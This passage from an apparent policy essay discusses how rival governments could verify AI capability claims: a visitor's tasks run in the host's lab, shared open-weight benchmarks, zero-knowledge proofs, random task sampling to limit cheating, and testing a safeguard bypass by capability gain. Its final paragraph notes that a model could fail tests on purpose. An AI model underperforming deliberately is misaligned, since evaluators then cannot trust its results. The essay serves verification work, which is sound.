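- **A visitor's tasks in the host's laboratory.** The visiting government brings new tasks, the host runs the model on its own computers, and only the agreed scores leave the building. The visitor never sees the parameters, though the host sees the tasks.
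- **A shared open-weight model.** Both governments run the same public model on the same test, and the gap between their scores shows how much their methods differ, much as the 1988 explosions did.
- **Mathematical proof of a run.** A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing its parameters. Making the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, so it is impractical for attacks that use tens of millions of tokens. It also can't show that the test was fair.

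Choosing tasks at random would strengthen the visitor's test. Suppose the visitor brings 100 tasks and the host has secretly learned 30 of them. If the visitor picks ten at random, the host will know three on average, but the chance that it knows all ten is about two in a million. The host could therefore raise its score by cheating but would be very unlikely to fake a perfect one. Short deadlines on tasks that take experts many hours would also limit secret human help.

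Governments can check some claims without access to the disputed model. Anthropic has proposed scoring a bypass partly by "capability gain", meaning how much more it lets the user do than existing tools. In June, an ally with Amazon's report could have tested GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 on the same software. If both found the flaws, the ally would have known that the bypass gave attackers little new capability, though not whether Mythos 5 was dangerous in other ways. Washington would have had to share the report, which it could have done safely once the software's maintainers had fixed the flaws.

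Rivals could most easily start with the shared open-weight test, because it is cheap and neither Washington nor Beijing would have to reveal a secret. Testing a closed model with a visitor's tasks would require much more trust. It would also confirm a government's claim to have a capability more reliably than its denial of one, because a model could fail on purpose and the government may have a stronger model that it didn't submit.
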